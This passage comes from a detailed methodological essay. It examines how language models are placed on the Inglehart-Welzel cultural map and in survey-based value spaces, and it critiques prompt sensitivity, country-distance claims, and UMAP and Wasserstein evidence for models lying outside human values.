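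Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, after whom the map is named, replied the same year in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*. They argued that the tests assume the wrong kind of measure. Thermometer readings should agree because temperature causes all of them. An index of living standards adds up income, housing and health because each contributes to the total, even if they don't rise and fall together within every country. Welzel and Inglehart treat their dimensions as indices of this kind. They judge them by whether national scores are related to factors such as democracy and economic development as theory predicts, and they find that the scores are.

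In *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021), Welzel and colleagues added that fixed answer scales cause some of the failures. If nearly everyone in a country chooses the top of a ten-point scale, the tests have little variation to correlate.

This reply is a reasonable defence of comparing countries' overall scores, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about petitions. If democracy makes petitions safer to sign, scores that include petitions will correlate with democracy even if values are identical everywhere. And if the axis is only a total, as this defence implies, readers can't tell from a country's position which values its people hold, because different combinations of answers add up to the same number.

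The defence is even harder to extend to AI models. Welzel and Inglehart justify the national scores by what those scores predict about countries. A model has no economy or political system to predict, so a researcher would need other evidence, such as a finding that models with higher self-expression scores give users different advice.

### Do models' answers vary together as people's do?

Placing a model on axes fitted to people also assumes that its answers correlate in the same way as people's answers. PCA can summarise ten answers in two numbers because people's answers are correlated. For example, people who consider God very important also tend to disapprove of abortion. If a model's answers don't follow such patterns, the formula still gives it a position, but that position doesn't indicate its likely answers to individual questions.

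Suppose a model is two standard deviations more secular than the average person on abortion, two standard deviations more religious on the importance of God, and average on everything else. On an equally weighted axis, the two answers cancel and the model lands in the middle, where many people are. If people's answers to these two questions follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 16,000 would show a gap this large between them. The label "neither traditional nor secular" would fit the model's position on the map but misdescribe its answers on abortion and God.

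Available evidence suggests that models often don't reproduce the human pattern unless the prompt leads them to. Nguyen and Ahmad cite Abdurahman and colleagues (2024), who found that language models standing in for people vary too little and don't reproduce the relationships between psychological measures seen in human samples. Eren and colleagues describe a study by Rozen and colleagues that compared the relationships among Schwartz's basic values in models and in people. The models' values were only weakly consistent with one another under general prompts, but the correlations came closer to those of humans when the prompt told a model which value to hold.

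The second result suggests that models have learned which values go together in people, but don't reliably follow that pattern by default. Most maps use general prompts such as "an average human being", and the pattern was weak with prompts of that kind. However, Rozen and colleagues studied Schwartz's values, so their result is only indirect evidence about the ten Inglehart-Welzel questions.

Some models' answers to those ten questions hardly vary. Nguyen and Ahmad report that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini always gave the maximum score of 10 when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable. An answer that never changes can't correlate with any other, so we can't use these models' responses to different prompts to tell whether that question belongs with the others on its axis.

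Eren and colleagues report what looks like evidence for the labels. They told five models to answer as people in 234 occupations and averaged the results by field. The averages for religion and theology moved towards the traditional end, while those for accounting, insurance and cybersecurity moved towards the secular end. These shifts fit the label, but they could come from very few questions. Telling a model that it works in theology will probably raise its answer about God, and on an axis of five equally weighted questions, a change of two standard deviations in that answer alone moves the dot by 0.4. Showing that the whole axis applies to models would require the answers on authority, national pride, abortion and children to move with it.

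Models' answers have some structure of their own. When Buyl and colleagues fitted directions to models alone, the first accounted for more than half of the variance in how the models rated political figures. But the study used different questions from the Inglehart-Welzel map and included no people, so it can't show whether models differ along the human axes or along others that the map would largely hide.

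## Position: where a model sits among countries

People quote a model's position among countries more than anything else on a map of model values. Tao and colleagues set the pattern in a 2024 *PNAS Nexus* paper, in which they measured the distance from five GPT models to each of 107 countries and territories on the Inglehart-Welzel map. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 4.10 from Jordan.

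GPT-4o is 3.9 map units closer to Finland than to Jordan, but only 0.01 units closer to Finland than to Andorra. The claim that Finland is its nearest country therefore depends on a very small difference. A model's nearest country is also not necessarily close to it. GPT-4-turbo was 0.21 units from the Netherlands and GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 from Sweden, but GPT-4 was 0.86 from its nearest country, Australia.

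All five models were towards the self-expression end of the horizontal axis. They varied more on the vertical axis, with no trend across versions. Tao and colleagues suggest that the lean towards self-expression may come from English prompts, the training text or the values of American developers, but their study can't separate these causes.

Even a model placed exactly on Finland's position could give quite different answers from Finns, because the two axes capture only 39% of the variation in individual people's answers. By the calculation used for PCA maps in section 2, the answers of two respondents whose dots coincide would typically still be 78% (√0.61) as far apart as those of two respondents picked at random.

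### Telling a model which country it is from

Tao and colleagues also tested cultural prompting, in which they told each model to answer as an average human being born and living in a named country. They then measured the distance between the model's new dot and that country's dot.

| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries with a closer match |
|---|---|---|---|
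| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Some of the improvements were very large. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distances from Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland also rose by more than 2. Its distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

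When told to answer as a Finn, GPT-4o was as far from Finland as its ordinary answers are from the average country. Its ordinary answers were only 0.20 from Finland, so nearly any change would have made the match worse, but that doesn't explain why it became so much worse. If GPT-4o's ordinary position had come from an accurate picture of Finnish opinion, naming Finland should have left that position roughly unchanged. The original match therefore probably had little to do with Finland.

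Part of the error may come from asking the model for a single answer. Suppose 60% of Finns say that most people can be trusted (an invented figure). A model that correctly plays a typical Finn will say so every time, so its trust score will be 100%, which is 0.8 standard deviations above the national average. Ten such answers can put the model far from Finland's dot on the map even if each is the most common answer in Finland.

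Daryani and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models what share of a population would choose each answer. They tested four recent models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries. When the prompt didn't name a country, the models were on average 0.49 to 0.62 from a country's latest survey position. Naming the country reduced this to between 0.15 and 0.24. These distances are on the equally weighted map described in section 5, where the average country is 0.40 from the centre. We can't compare them directly with distances on Tao and colleagues' map because the units differ.

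Naming the country removed 61% to 71% of the distance for these four models, but only 35% to 39% for GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o in the earlier study. The newer models, the request for percentages, and the different map and set of countries could all have contributed to the difference.

Claude, GPT and Qwen still placed countries too far towards self-expression, but Gemini did not. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were four of the five countries with the largest errors, so Taiwan was misplaced in both studies. The models' pictures of countries also seem out of date. Among the 36 countries whose values had clearly changed, Claude's answers were closest to the latest survey for only 36%, and on average they best matched a survey 7 years older. Naming the year of the latest survey hardly helped.

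A country's dot can mix old and new opinion. Tao and colleagues average each country's surveys from 2005 to 2022, so a model that perfectly described current opinion in a fast-changing country would still appear away from that country's dot.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages and found that naming a country brought the answers closer to that country's than translating the questions into its language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in English. Whatever the prompt, the models remained biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

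### How far a dot moves when only the wording changes

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad tested how much a model's position depends on the wording of the instruction. They used 12 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine small models that anyone can download. Each model answered the ten map questions under 30 versions of the instruction, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent (such as "an average person" or "a typical individual") with three tones. The standard tone was neutral, the friendly one used phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative one told the model to "be direct". They also repeated one version ten times with different random seeds.

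For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across versions) / spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. For GPT-4o's answers about happiness, the two spreads in the numerator are 0.32 and 0.38, which add up to 0.70. The average answers of the 12 models have a spread of 0.59, so the ratio is 0.70/0.59 = 1.19. When the ratio is above 1, one model's answers vary more than different models' average answers do, so a single answer can't reliably distinguish that model from the others.

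Of the 117 model-question pairs that had a ratio, 49 (42%) were above 1 and 14 were above 2. The highest ratio was 5.56, for the Arabic-focused model AceGPT-7B on abortion. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o-mini's on only two, so the two models weren't equally consistent despite belonging to the same family. Abortion was the least reliable question overall, with a median ratio of 1.38.

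Small changes to a question's wording also affected the results. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, the median ratio for that question was 1.45 rather than 0.95. They changed the wording partly to stop AceGPT-7B from refusing to answer.

Refusals left two models without a position, because the map formula requires all ten answers. Llama3.1-8B gave no usable answer on homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 versions, and AceGPT-7B gave none on national pride. To illustrate, Nguyen and Ahmad gave AceGPT-7B the midpoint of the national pride scale, which placed it near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. They don't treat this as a real position.

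Whether a model refuses can also depend on the settings. At a higher temperature, which makes word choices more random, AceGPT-7B gave a usable answer on national pride in five of ten attempts. Daryani and colleagues discarded refusals and asked again. This keeps a model on the map, but its position may then depend on answers it rarely gives.

Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units but Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tones moved models towards self-expression and secular values.

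A shift of 2.41 would be enough to cover the gap between two well-known models. In the standard tone, GPT-4o is at (3.66, 0.18) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is at (1.28, 0.39), so the distance between them is

√((3.66 − 1.28)² + (0.18 − 0.39)²) = 2.39

The most sensitive model in the study moved as far as the distance between these two dots, with no change to the model or the questions. But an auditor who saw the two dots would probably conclude that the models have clearly different values.

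Tone may not close this particular gap, because that depends on how far GPT-4o and Claude move and in which directions. Mistral-7B is also an extreme case. It gave a usable answer about God under only 18 of the 30 versions, and those answers had a standard deviation of 3.74 on a ten-point scale, so they must have included values near both ends.

### Is the ratio too strict?

The ratio describes the noise in single answers, but a dot on the map is an average. Averaging ten answers with independent random errors divides the error by √10, or about 3.2. If all the noise were independent and random, only one of the 117 ratios would stay clearly above 1 after this averaging. Tao and colleagues already average over ten wordings, so the 42% figure makes their dots look less reliable than they probably are.

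Nguyen and Ahmad also raise the ratio, as they acknowledge, by adding the standard deviations of the two kinds of noise. Independent errors partly cancel, so the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. With the figures in their paper, this reduces the number of ratios above 1 from 49 to about 37, or 32%. They ran GPT-4o at its default temperature throughout, so its spread across versions already includes some randomness, and adding the spread across seeds counts that randomness twice. Claude's ratios, by contrast, are minimums, because Anthropic's interface doesn't let users set a seed and they therefore recorded no variation across seeds.

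Averaging over wordings doesn't remove the effect of tone, however. If all ten wordings are neutral, their average gives the model's position under a neutral tone, and adding more neutral wordings won't change that. Using neutral wordings is defensible, since a neutral instruction is closest to how an interviewer would ask. But people who use the model will write in other tones, and an auditor can't tell from the dot how the answers would change.

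Tone affects comparisons between models less than comparisons between models and countries. If an instruction to be combative moves every model by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between models stay the same. But the countries don't move, because the survey respondents never received that instruction, so every model's distance from Finland changes.

The denominator is also a problem because it measures how much models differ from one another, not how much countries do. Suppose that on a ten-point question the standard deviation is 0.5 among the models' averages and 2 among national averages, and the noise is 0.6 (invented figures). The ratio is 1.2, so the question fails the test. But the noise is less than a third of the spread between countries, and the answers could still show that the models resemble permissive countries more than strict ones. Removing one unusual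 model from the panel would also change every other model's ratio, even though their answers had not changed.

The ratio is therefore too strict for testing which half of the map a model is in, and too lenient for testing which country is nearest to it. Even if a model's dot moved by only 0.3 map units from one wording to the next, an average over ten wordings would be uncertain by about 0.1, which is ten times the difference between GPT-4o's distances from Finland and Andorra.

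A low ratio doesn't guarantee steady answers either. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of only 0.57, but its answer differed from its first in 25 of the 29 other versions. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale, which is small compared with the differences between models on that question. Most of the changes were small differences of degree, so they matter more for finding the nearest country than for deciding whether the model is broadly permissive.

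### The half of the map and the nearest country

The lean towards self-expression has held up well. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including four Chinese models, were in the self-expression half, with horizontal positions from 0.88 to 6.05. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) found the same lean in five other open-weight models, which anyone can download.

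*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) points in a similar direction using a different kind of test. It compares three leading models' responses to personal dilemmas in ten countries with World Values Survey answers. The models were generally more individualist than the survey respondents, most of all for Nigeria, and were less individualist only for Japan. This is loose support because individualism isn't the same as self-expression, but it doesn't depend on the map's ten questions or its weights.

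The lean may come from a few questions. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that models give fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some issues, such as social tolerance. Homosexuality is one of the five questions on the self-expression axis, and several models always give it the maximum score of 10 (section 5). If people average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 3.5 (invented figures), that answer is 1.6 standard deviations above average. On an equally weighted axis, it moves the model 0.31 towards self-expression, even if the model is average on the other four questions. Countries on Daryani and colleagues' map lie within about 0.70 of the centre on each axis, so this one answer could move a model nearly halfway to the edge.

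Vertical positions vary far more. In Nguyen and Ahmad's results, they run from −1.72 for GPT-4o-mini to 3.96 for Qwen2.5-3B. The average position of the ten models is 0.39 map units from the reference position Nguyen and Ahmad quote from Tao and colleagues, but GPT-4o-mini is 3.9 units from that average. GPT-4o-mini is also among the most consistent models they tested, so its unusual position is unlikely to be random error, and averaging more prompts wouldn't bring it much closer to GPT-4o, which is 3.1 units away.

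Claims about the nearest country or region don't replicate well. Nguyen and Ahmad place GPT-4o 0.45 from that reference position, which they describe in one place as GPT-4o's and in another as the average of the GPT models. If it is GPT-4o's, the two studies' positions for the model differ by more than twice the distance from GPT-4o to Finland. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma-4-31B to answer as a typical human and found it among the Catholic countries of Europe. Tao and colleagues' models were closest to the Protestant and English-speaking countries.

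Asking a model to answer as someone in a particular job can also change which region it is nearest to. In the study of occupations described in section 5, Eren and colleagues found that answers given as a counsellor or computer scientist were closest to Protestant Europe. Answers given as an accountant or cybersecurity specialist were closer to the Confucian region, which includes Japan and China, and those for religion and theology were closest to the English-speaking countries. Most fields stayed on the self-expression side. An auditor can have some confidence that a model leans towards self-expression, but should show that the result holds under other reasonable prompts before writing "resembles Finland" in a report.

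### Prompts written to shrink the distance

If distance on the map measures cultural bias, a developer can search for the prompt that minimizes that distance. Eren and colleagues did this with DSPy, a program that improves prompts automatically. One model proposes new versions of the instruction that tells a second model which country to represent. The second model answers the ten questions under each version, and DSPy keeps the instructions that place that model's dots closest to the countries' dots.

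For four of the five models, all except Llama 3.3, the best setup reduced distances more than a handwritten instruction did. With the tuned instruction, GPT-OSS 120B was 4.29 map units closer to Jordan than when it was given no country, but only 0.14 closer to the United States.

Each instruction was chosen using 80% of the countries and tested on the remaining 20%. This rules out an instruction that works only for the countries used to choose it. But the test used the same ten questions and the same map, so it can't rule out an instruction that works only for those questions, or only for the two weighted sums that the map displays.

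Very different sets of answers can put a dot in the same place (section 2), so DSPy can select an instruction that puts the model's dot at a country's position without making the model give that country's actual answers.

Eren and colleagues judge success by the map distance, so their results can't show whether agreement on individual questions improves when that distance shrinks. Abels and colleagues tested a related idea on 35 World Values Survey questions that aren't used for the map. They turned real respondents' answers to the map questions into short written descriptions. A model then answered the 35 questions as each of these people, and the researchers averaged the results for each country.

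For most combinations of model and country, this method predicted national averages better than naming only the country. The improvement was greatest for countries poorly represented in training data, such as Ghana. The answers to the map questions therefore contain information about people's other values. But the models received a description of each answer, not a position on the map, so the result supports using the questions, but not the two coordinates. The simulated populations also varied much less than real ones until the researchers corrected for this.

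A model could match a population's answers to each question separately and still not reproduce which answers go together. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares two ways of making a model answer like particular groups in the World Values Survey. Training the model further on a group's answers came closer to the share of people who chose each option. Telling the model to play a member of the group did slightly better at reproducing the correlations between answers, but neither method matched the human correlations. A developer could therefore match a country's dot on the map, and even its average answer to each question, while simulating people whose combinations of opinions are rare in that country.

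### The people behind a country's dot

A country's dot also conceals how differently its citizens answer. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, measured how closely ten models agreed with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. For each question, they calculated

agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

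and averaged the results over all the questions that every model had answered. If a model chooses 1 and a person chooses 3 on a five-point scale, their agreement is 0.6.

Averaged over the ten models, agreement was highest for Sweden and lowest for Bulgaria. The difference was 0.09, larger than that between any two social groups in the study. Muslims and Protestants, for example, were about 0.05 apart, and people who felt financially comfortable were 0.04 above those who were struggling most. Reweighting the samples so that every country had a similar mix of ages, incomes, religions and so on hardly changed the gaps between countries. A map of countries therefore does show real differences in whom the models agree with.

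Even so, country alone explained only 7.3% to 27.8% of the variation in a model's agreement with individuals, and between 15% and 22% for most models. We can estimate how much countries overlap from these shares and the differences between national averages. If agreement follows a bell curve with the same spread in every country, a typical model would agree more with a randomly chosen Bulgarian than with a randomly chosen Swede about one time in nine. For two countries whose averages differ by a more ordinary amount, the model would agree more with the person from the country with lower average agreement about one time in three.

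These estimates apply to Europe, and countries would probably explain more of the variation in a worldwide survey. The estimates also depend on which questions are used. On the 21 questions about Schwartz's basic values, country explained a much smaller share of the variation for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium 3.5.

A company that chooses a model because the model's dot is close to its market's dot will therefore still serve many customers who disagree with the model. Describing each customer to the model may not solve this. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested two small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on 42 questions from the same European survey. The prompts described the demographic background of 685 respondents from each country, but the models' answers barely correlated with those respondents' own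 answers.

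## Separation: the claim that models lie outside human values

Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models share a compact set of values outside the human range, a pattern they call value crystallization. On their UMAP map of 106 models and about 95,000 survey respondents, the closed models (those not offered for download) form small clumps beyond the edge of the human cloud, while the open ones partly overlap it. The paper is inconsistent on this point, since the heading of the figure that contains the map describes the models as "within human value space".

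The findings come from two different spaces:

| Finding | Where they measured it |
|---|---|
| Closed models sit beyond the edge of the human cloud | Flat map |
| A model's radius averages 0.159 for closed models and 0.110 for open ones | Flat map |
| Training and reasoning move models by certain distances and angles | Flat map |
| Models' distance from the average human answer is 0.984 (closed) and 0.752 (open) | Ten dimensions |
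| Most models are further from their nearest country than any two countries are from each other (at most 0.484) | Ten dimensions |
| Differences in average answers make up 91.9% of the squared gap | Ten dimensions |
| 11 of 21 models vary less than the least varied country | Ten dimensions |

Distances from the human centre are available for five GPT models both in ten dimensions and on the two-dimensional map, and the models' order differs between the two. GPT-4o is the closest of the five in ten dimensions, at 0.95, but the furthest on the map, at 5.28. GPT-4o-mini is the furthest in ten dimensions and the second closest on the map.

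Some trends that Zhang and colleagues describe don't fit their own map distances either. They write that later Qwen models lie progressively further from people, but in their table of untuned models, the first generation of Qwen averages 5.9 map units from the human centre and the third generation 3.6. GPT-2, from 2019, is as far from the human centre as GPT-4.1. They also report that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, moves Qwen models almost directly towards people, but only nine of 18 Qwen models ended up closer. The result for reasoning is more consistent, with 15 of the 18 tuned Qwen models closer to people on the map when they reason before answering.

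### Can UMAP show that a point is outside?

Zhang and colleagues projected the models onto a map already fixed by the human respondents, and left the settings and construction details to a supplement. *Embedding new data*, a guide to a version of the UMAP program called uwot, describes the usual three-step procedure for adding points to a finished map. The program finds the new point's nearest neighbours among the original points in the full space. It then places the new dot at the weighted average of those neighbours' positions on the map. Finally, it adjusts the dot in small steps, as in an ordinary UMAP, while the original dots stay fixed.

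UMAP first places a model at a weighted average of the positions of its nearest people, so it starts among them however unusual its answers are. Later steps can push it outwards, but UMAP rescales each point's distances to its neighbours, so how far the model moves on the map is a poor guide to how far its answers are from people's.

This procedure can also make models look more alike than they are, because the program compares new points only with the original ones, not with one another. Suppose people's scores on some scale run from 0 to 1, and three models score 2, 3 and 4. The people nearest to all three models are the same, those with scores close to 1, so the models start at nearly the same spot on the map. The map then shows them as a tight clump at the edge of the human points, even though the gap between each model and the next is as wide as the whole human range.

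*Transforming New Data with UMAP*, part of the documentation for umap-learn, the standard Python version of the program, covers adding new data to an existing map only when the new data has the same overall distribution as the old. *Transforming New Data with Parametric UMAP*, from the same documentation, shows a case where the distributions differ. It fits a map to about 27,000 images of handwritten digits with every 2 removed, then adds 30,000 images that include the 2s. Many of the 2s land on top of other digits, and some are scattered between them. A version that uses a neural network has a similar problem until it trains on the new images, after which the 2s form their own cluster.

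Including the unusual points from the beginning doesn't reliably help, because UMAP and t-SNE can both hide outliers (section 3). *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) applies UMAP to two-dimensional data with two clusters and two outliers. Although no dimensions need to be removed, UMAP still puts the outliers into the clusters. The paper attributes this to UMAP's rule of linking every point to its nearest neighbour. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024), t-SNE put some outliers, which were photographs of textures, into compact clusters of deer, trucks and cars.

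The outcome is different when the unusual points resemble one another. *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP* (Islam and Fleischer, 2024) found that faulty X-ray images form separate clusters, each containing images with the same kind of error. If Zhang and colleagues had fitted the map to people and models together, each model would have contributed up to 625 points, one for each context. Most of the nearest neighbours of a model's point would probably have come from the same model, so UMAP would have drawn a separate cluster whether the model differed slightly or extremely from people.

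UMAP can also exaggerate isolation, as it did with the outliers on the maps of language models' internal states in section 4. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, outliers appeared in only two of 15 text samples, but one of those samples had 137. Whether a model's dot falls inside or beyond the human edge is therefore weak evidence of whether the model is within the human range.

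### How far apart two populations are

The ten-dimensional results are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues treat each model as a population by collecting its answer vectors across many contexts, then compare this cloud of vectors with the cloud of respondents from each country. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least effort needed to reshape one cloud into the other, based on how much has to move and how far. Their version assumes that both clouds are bell-shaped, so the squared distance is the squared distance between the clouds' averages plus a term for how much their spreads and shapes differ.

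With a single score, the formula is simple:

(Wasserstein distance)² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

If a model averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a country averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 (invented figures), the squared distance is 0.3² + 0.15² = 0.09 + 0.0225 = 0.1125. The distance is 0.34, and the difference in averages accounts for 80% of the squared distance.

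The two most different countries in the survey are 0.484 apart by this measure, and most models are further than that from even their closest country. The difference in averages makes up 91.9% of the squared gap, so the gap exists mainly because models' typical answers differ from those of every country, and their narrow spread adds little to it.

This doesn't put the models outside the range of individual people, because a single person would usually fail the same test. We can treat a respondent who always gives the same answers as a population with no spread. The squared distance from that respondent to the human population is then the respondent's squared distance from the human average plus the variance of the whole human population. Zhang and colleagues sorted their respondents into five groups, or archetypes, which give a minimum for that variance. The squared distances of the group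 centres from the overall average, weighted by group size, add up to 0.15. A typical respondent is therefore at least √(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.55 from the human population, which is more than 0.484. The distance to the respondent's closest country would be somewhat smaller, but the estimate leaves out variation within each archetype, which would increase the distance.

The archetypes also make the word "outside" questionable. Nine of the 12 closed models in the paper's main table are nearest to the fifth archetype, whose members score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. A note to the table says that this archetype lies outside the natural range of human values, but it is made up of about 10,000 survey respondents, 10.5% of the total. Three closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Doubao 1.5, are closer to the human average (0.54 to 0.64 away) than the centre of this human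 group is (0.69 away).

Most of the other closed models are between 0.92 and 1.14 away, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.5 away. These models could be outside the human range, but only if no respondents answer similarly.

### Were people and models scored alike?

A difference in average scores between people and models is meaningful only if both are scored in the same way, but the paper gives a different formula for each. For people, a value's score is the average of their answers to the relevant questions, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For models, the formula adds the expected answers to questions that count towards the value and subtracts the expected answers to questions that count against it.

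Suppose 20 questions bear on a value, 15 for it and five against, and a person and a model both answer every one at the midpoint. The human formula gives 0.5. The model formula, divided by the number of questions, gives (15 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5)/20 = 0.25. A gap of 0.25 on all ten values would put the two 0.79 apart even though their answers were identical. The closed models' reported average distance is 0.98. Zhang and colleagues must have rescaled the models' sums, because raw sums over dozens of questions would be much larger than the distances they report. They may also have handled the negative questions the same way for people and models. The claim about displacement depends on whether they did, which their released code would show.

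The models also answered in 625 contexts that no human respondent faced, combining five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues find that such contexts change models' scores, especially on power, stimulation and hedonism. Some of the distance between models and people could therefore come from the contexts, and comparing them using only neutral prompts would remove that part.

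Some of the ten scores may depend on very few questions. When Zhang and colleagues steered two small models towards new values, every change in stimulation was a multiple of 0.125, the step size produced by averaging two five-option questions. Every change in power was close to a multiple of one sixth, the step size produced by averaging two four-option questions. An average of dozens of questions would change in much smaller steps. Each score counts equally in the ten-dimensional distance, so if the map uses the same questions, a model could end up far from people by giving extreme answers to two of them. Stimulation is the highest-ranked value for nine of the 12 closed models.

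The stimulation score may include other questions too. Five language models decided by majority vote which questions count towards which values. For a four-option question about the importance of friends, all five chose stimulation and conformity. Schwartz's benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to you, seems a better fit. Such mislabelling affects people and models equally, so it can't create a gap between them, but it changes what a gap in "stimulation" means.

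### Are the models tightly packed?

The paper describes the closed models as "the most tightly packed clusters", but in its table the open models have the smaller average radius (0.110), which means their clouds are tighter. The printed average for the closed models is 0.159, but the 12 listed average 0.186, so the difference is larger than printed. The 0.159 figure is correct only if Claude Opus 4.6, which has the largest radius in the table, is left out. Without either of the two Claude models, the closed models average 0.129, which is still larger than 0.110.

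"Tightly packed" could instead mean that different models lie close to one another, but in the full ten dimensions at least some of them do not. Doubao 1.5 is 0.536 from the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505, so the two must be at least 0.97 apart. No two countries' averages can be more than 0.484 apart, because the Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the distance between averages. The two models are therefore at least twice as far apart as any two countries' averages. Eight of the 12 closed models are at similar distances from the human average and could form a compact group, but OpenAI made six of those eight.

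In ten dimensions, 11 of 21 models vary less than any country. This is partly due to the method, because Zhang and colleagues record the average answer that a model's probabilities imply, not single replies. If a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each in every context, its score is always 0.5 and its spread is zero. A country split evenly between yes and no has a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible. Replies drawn at random from the model would have the same spread as the country's answers, but averaging removes it.

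The effect of averaging the probabilities depends on the number of questions behind each score. The variance of one answer on a scale from 0 to 1 is at most 0.25. If the random parts of a model's answers are independent, averaging over 40 questions reduces that to about 0.006 per score, or 0.06 over all ten scores. People's variance is at least 0.15, so with 40 questions per score, averaging the probabilities couldn't explain the whole difference. With only two questions, it could remove a variance of up to 0.125 from a single score. But it doesn't change a model's average, so it can't explain the 91.9% of the gap that comes from differences in averages.

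A model's cloud should also be narrower than a country's because it shows how one respondent's answers vary between situations, while a country's cloud shows how thousands of people differ. If one person answered the survey 625 times, their answers would probably vary less than a whole country's too. The narrow spread supports Zhang and colleagues' warning against using a single model in place of a population, but it isn't evidence that a model's values are unlike those of any person.

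### A test of whether models are outside

A nearest-neighbour test could check whether a model lies outside the range of human values without using a map. It would measure the distance from each model to the respondent with the most similar ten scores, and from each respondent to the nearest other respondent. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99% of respondents have another respondent within 0.25 of them. A model whose nearest respondent is 0.15 away would be within the human range, however far it lies from the average, while a model whose nearest respondent is 0.6 away would be outside it.

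A model's distance from the human average doesn't show whether it lies outside human values. Some people are far from the average but have many others near them. A model can also be close to the average and still be outside, if it has a combination of scores that no person has.

A fair comparison would score people and models with the same formula, and would use neutral prompts and single replies from the models instead of averaged probabilities. A further check would be to remove all the respondents from one country and measure how far each of them is from the nearest person in any other country. That would show how isolated an unfamiliar human population looks, which is a better standard for models than the distance between similar people from the same country.

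Zhang and colleagues clustered 20,000 respondents into the five archetypes, then gave each of the remaining 75,000 or so the archetype of the nearest person in that sample. Running the same nearest-person search on the models would produce the distances required for this test.

### A t-SNE map with distances to back it up

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also maps models apart from people. It compares five models with 15 countries on 180 opinion questions, with every answer rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The models were prompted to answer as people from each country, first with a prompt from earlier research and then with one that the program DSPy had tuned using half of the questions. On the t-SNE map for each prompt, the countries form a close group and the models are scattered away from it. Khan and colleagues state that their conclusions depend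 on the distances between answers and that the maps only illustrate them.

They then used the full answer vectors to divide the average distance between models and countries by the average distance between countries. The ratio was 6.14 with the first prompt and 1.94 with the tuned one. Even the best model had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38. Models and countries look about equally separated on the two t-SNE maps, although the first ratio is about three times the second.

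Khan and colleagues used permutation tests to test whether chance could explain the difference. A program repeatedly shuffles the labels that mark each distance as between two countries or between a country and a model, and counts how often the shuffled data show a difference as large as the real one. No shuffle produced a difference that large with either prompt.

The test shows that the two kinds of distance differ, but not that the models are unlike individual people. Each country's vector summarises many respondents, while a model gives single answers. Khan and colleagues put the typical variation between countries at 0.114 per question. If a person's answers typically differed from their own country's average by 0.3 (an invented figure), that person would be about √(0.3² + 0.114²) = 0.32 per question from another country's average, or 2.8 times the typical variation between countries.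 By this measure, an ordinary person could therefore appear further outside human values than the models did with the tuned prompt.

The larger ratio, 6.14, has a different problem. If countries typically differ by 0.114 per question, the models were about 0.7 from a typical country on a scale from 0 to 1, while random answers would be only about 0.4 away. Models that are farther away than random answers may have misread the direction of the answer scale or the format of the question. The tuned prompt included worked examples, which could have corrected such a mistake and may explain why the ratio fell so sharply.

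## What the plotted answers measure

If the models in Khan and colleagues' study misread the answer scale, their dots lay far from people because of the questionnaire, and no projection could have corrected that. Anyone who reads a model's values off a map relies on four premises about the answers behind its dot:

1. The answers are stable, so asking again or in another format gives much the same result.
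2. They generalise, so the questions on the survey indicate how the model would answer others.
3. They express the model's own leanings and not just what it knows about people.
4. Those leanings show in what the model does for its users.

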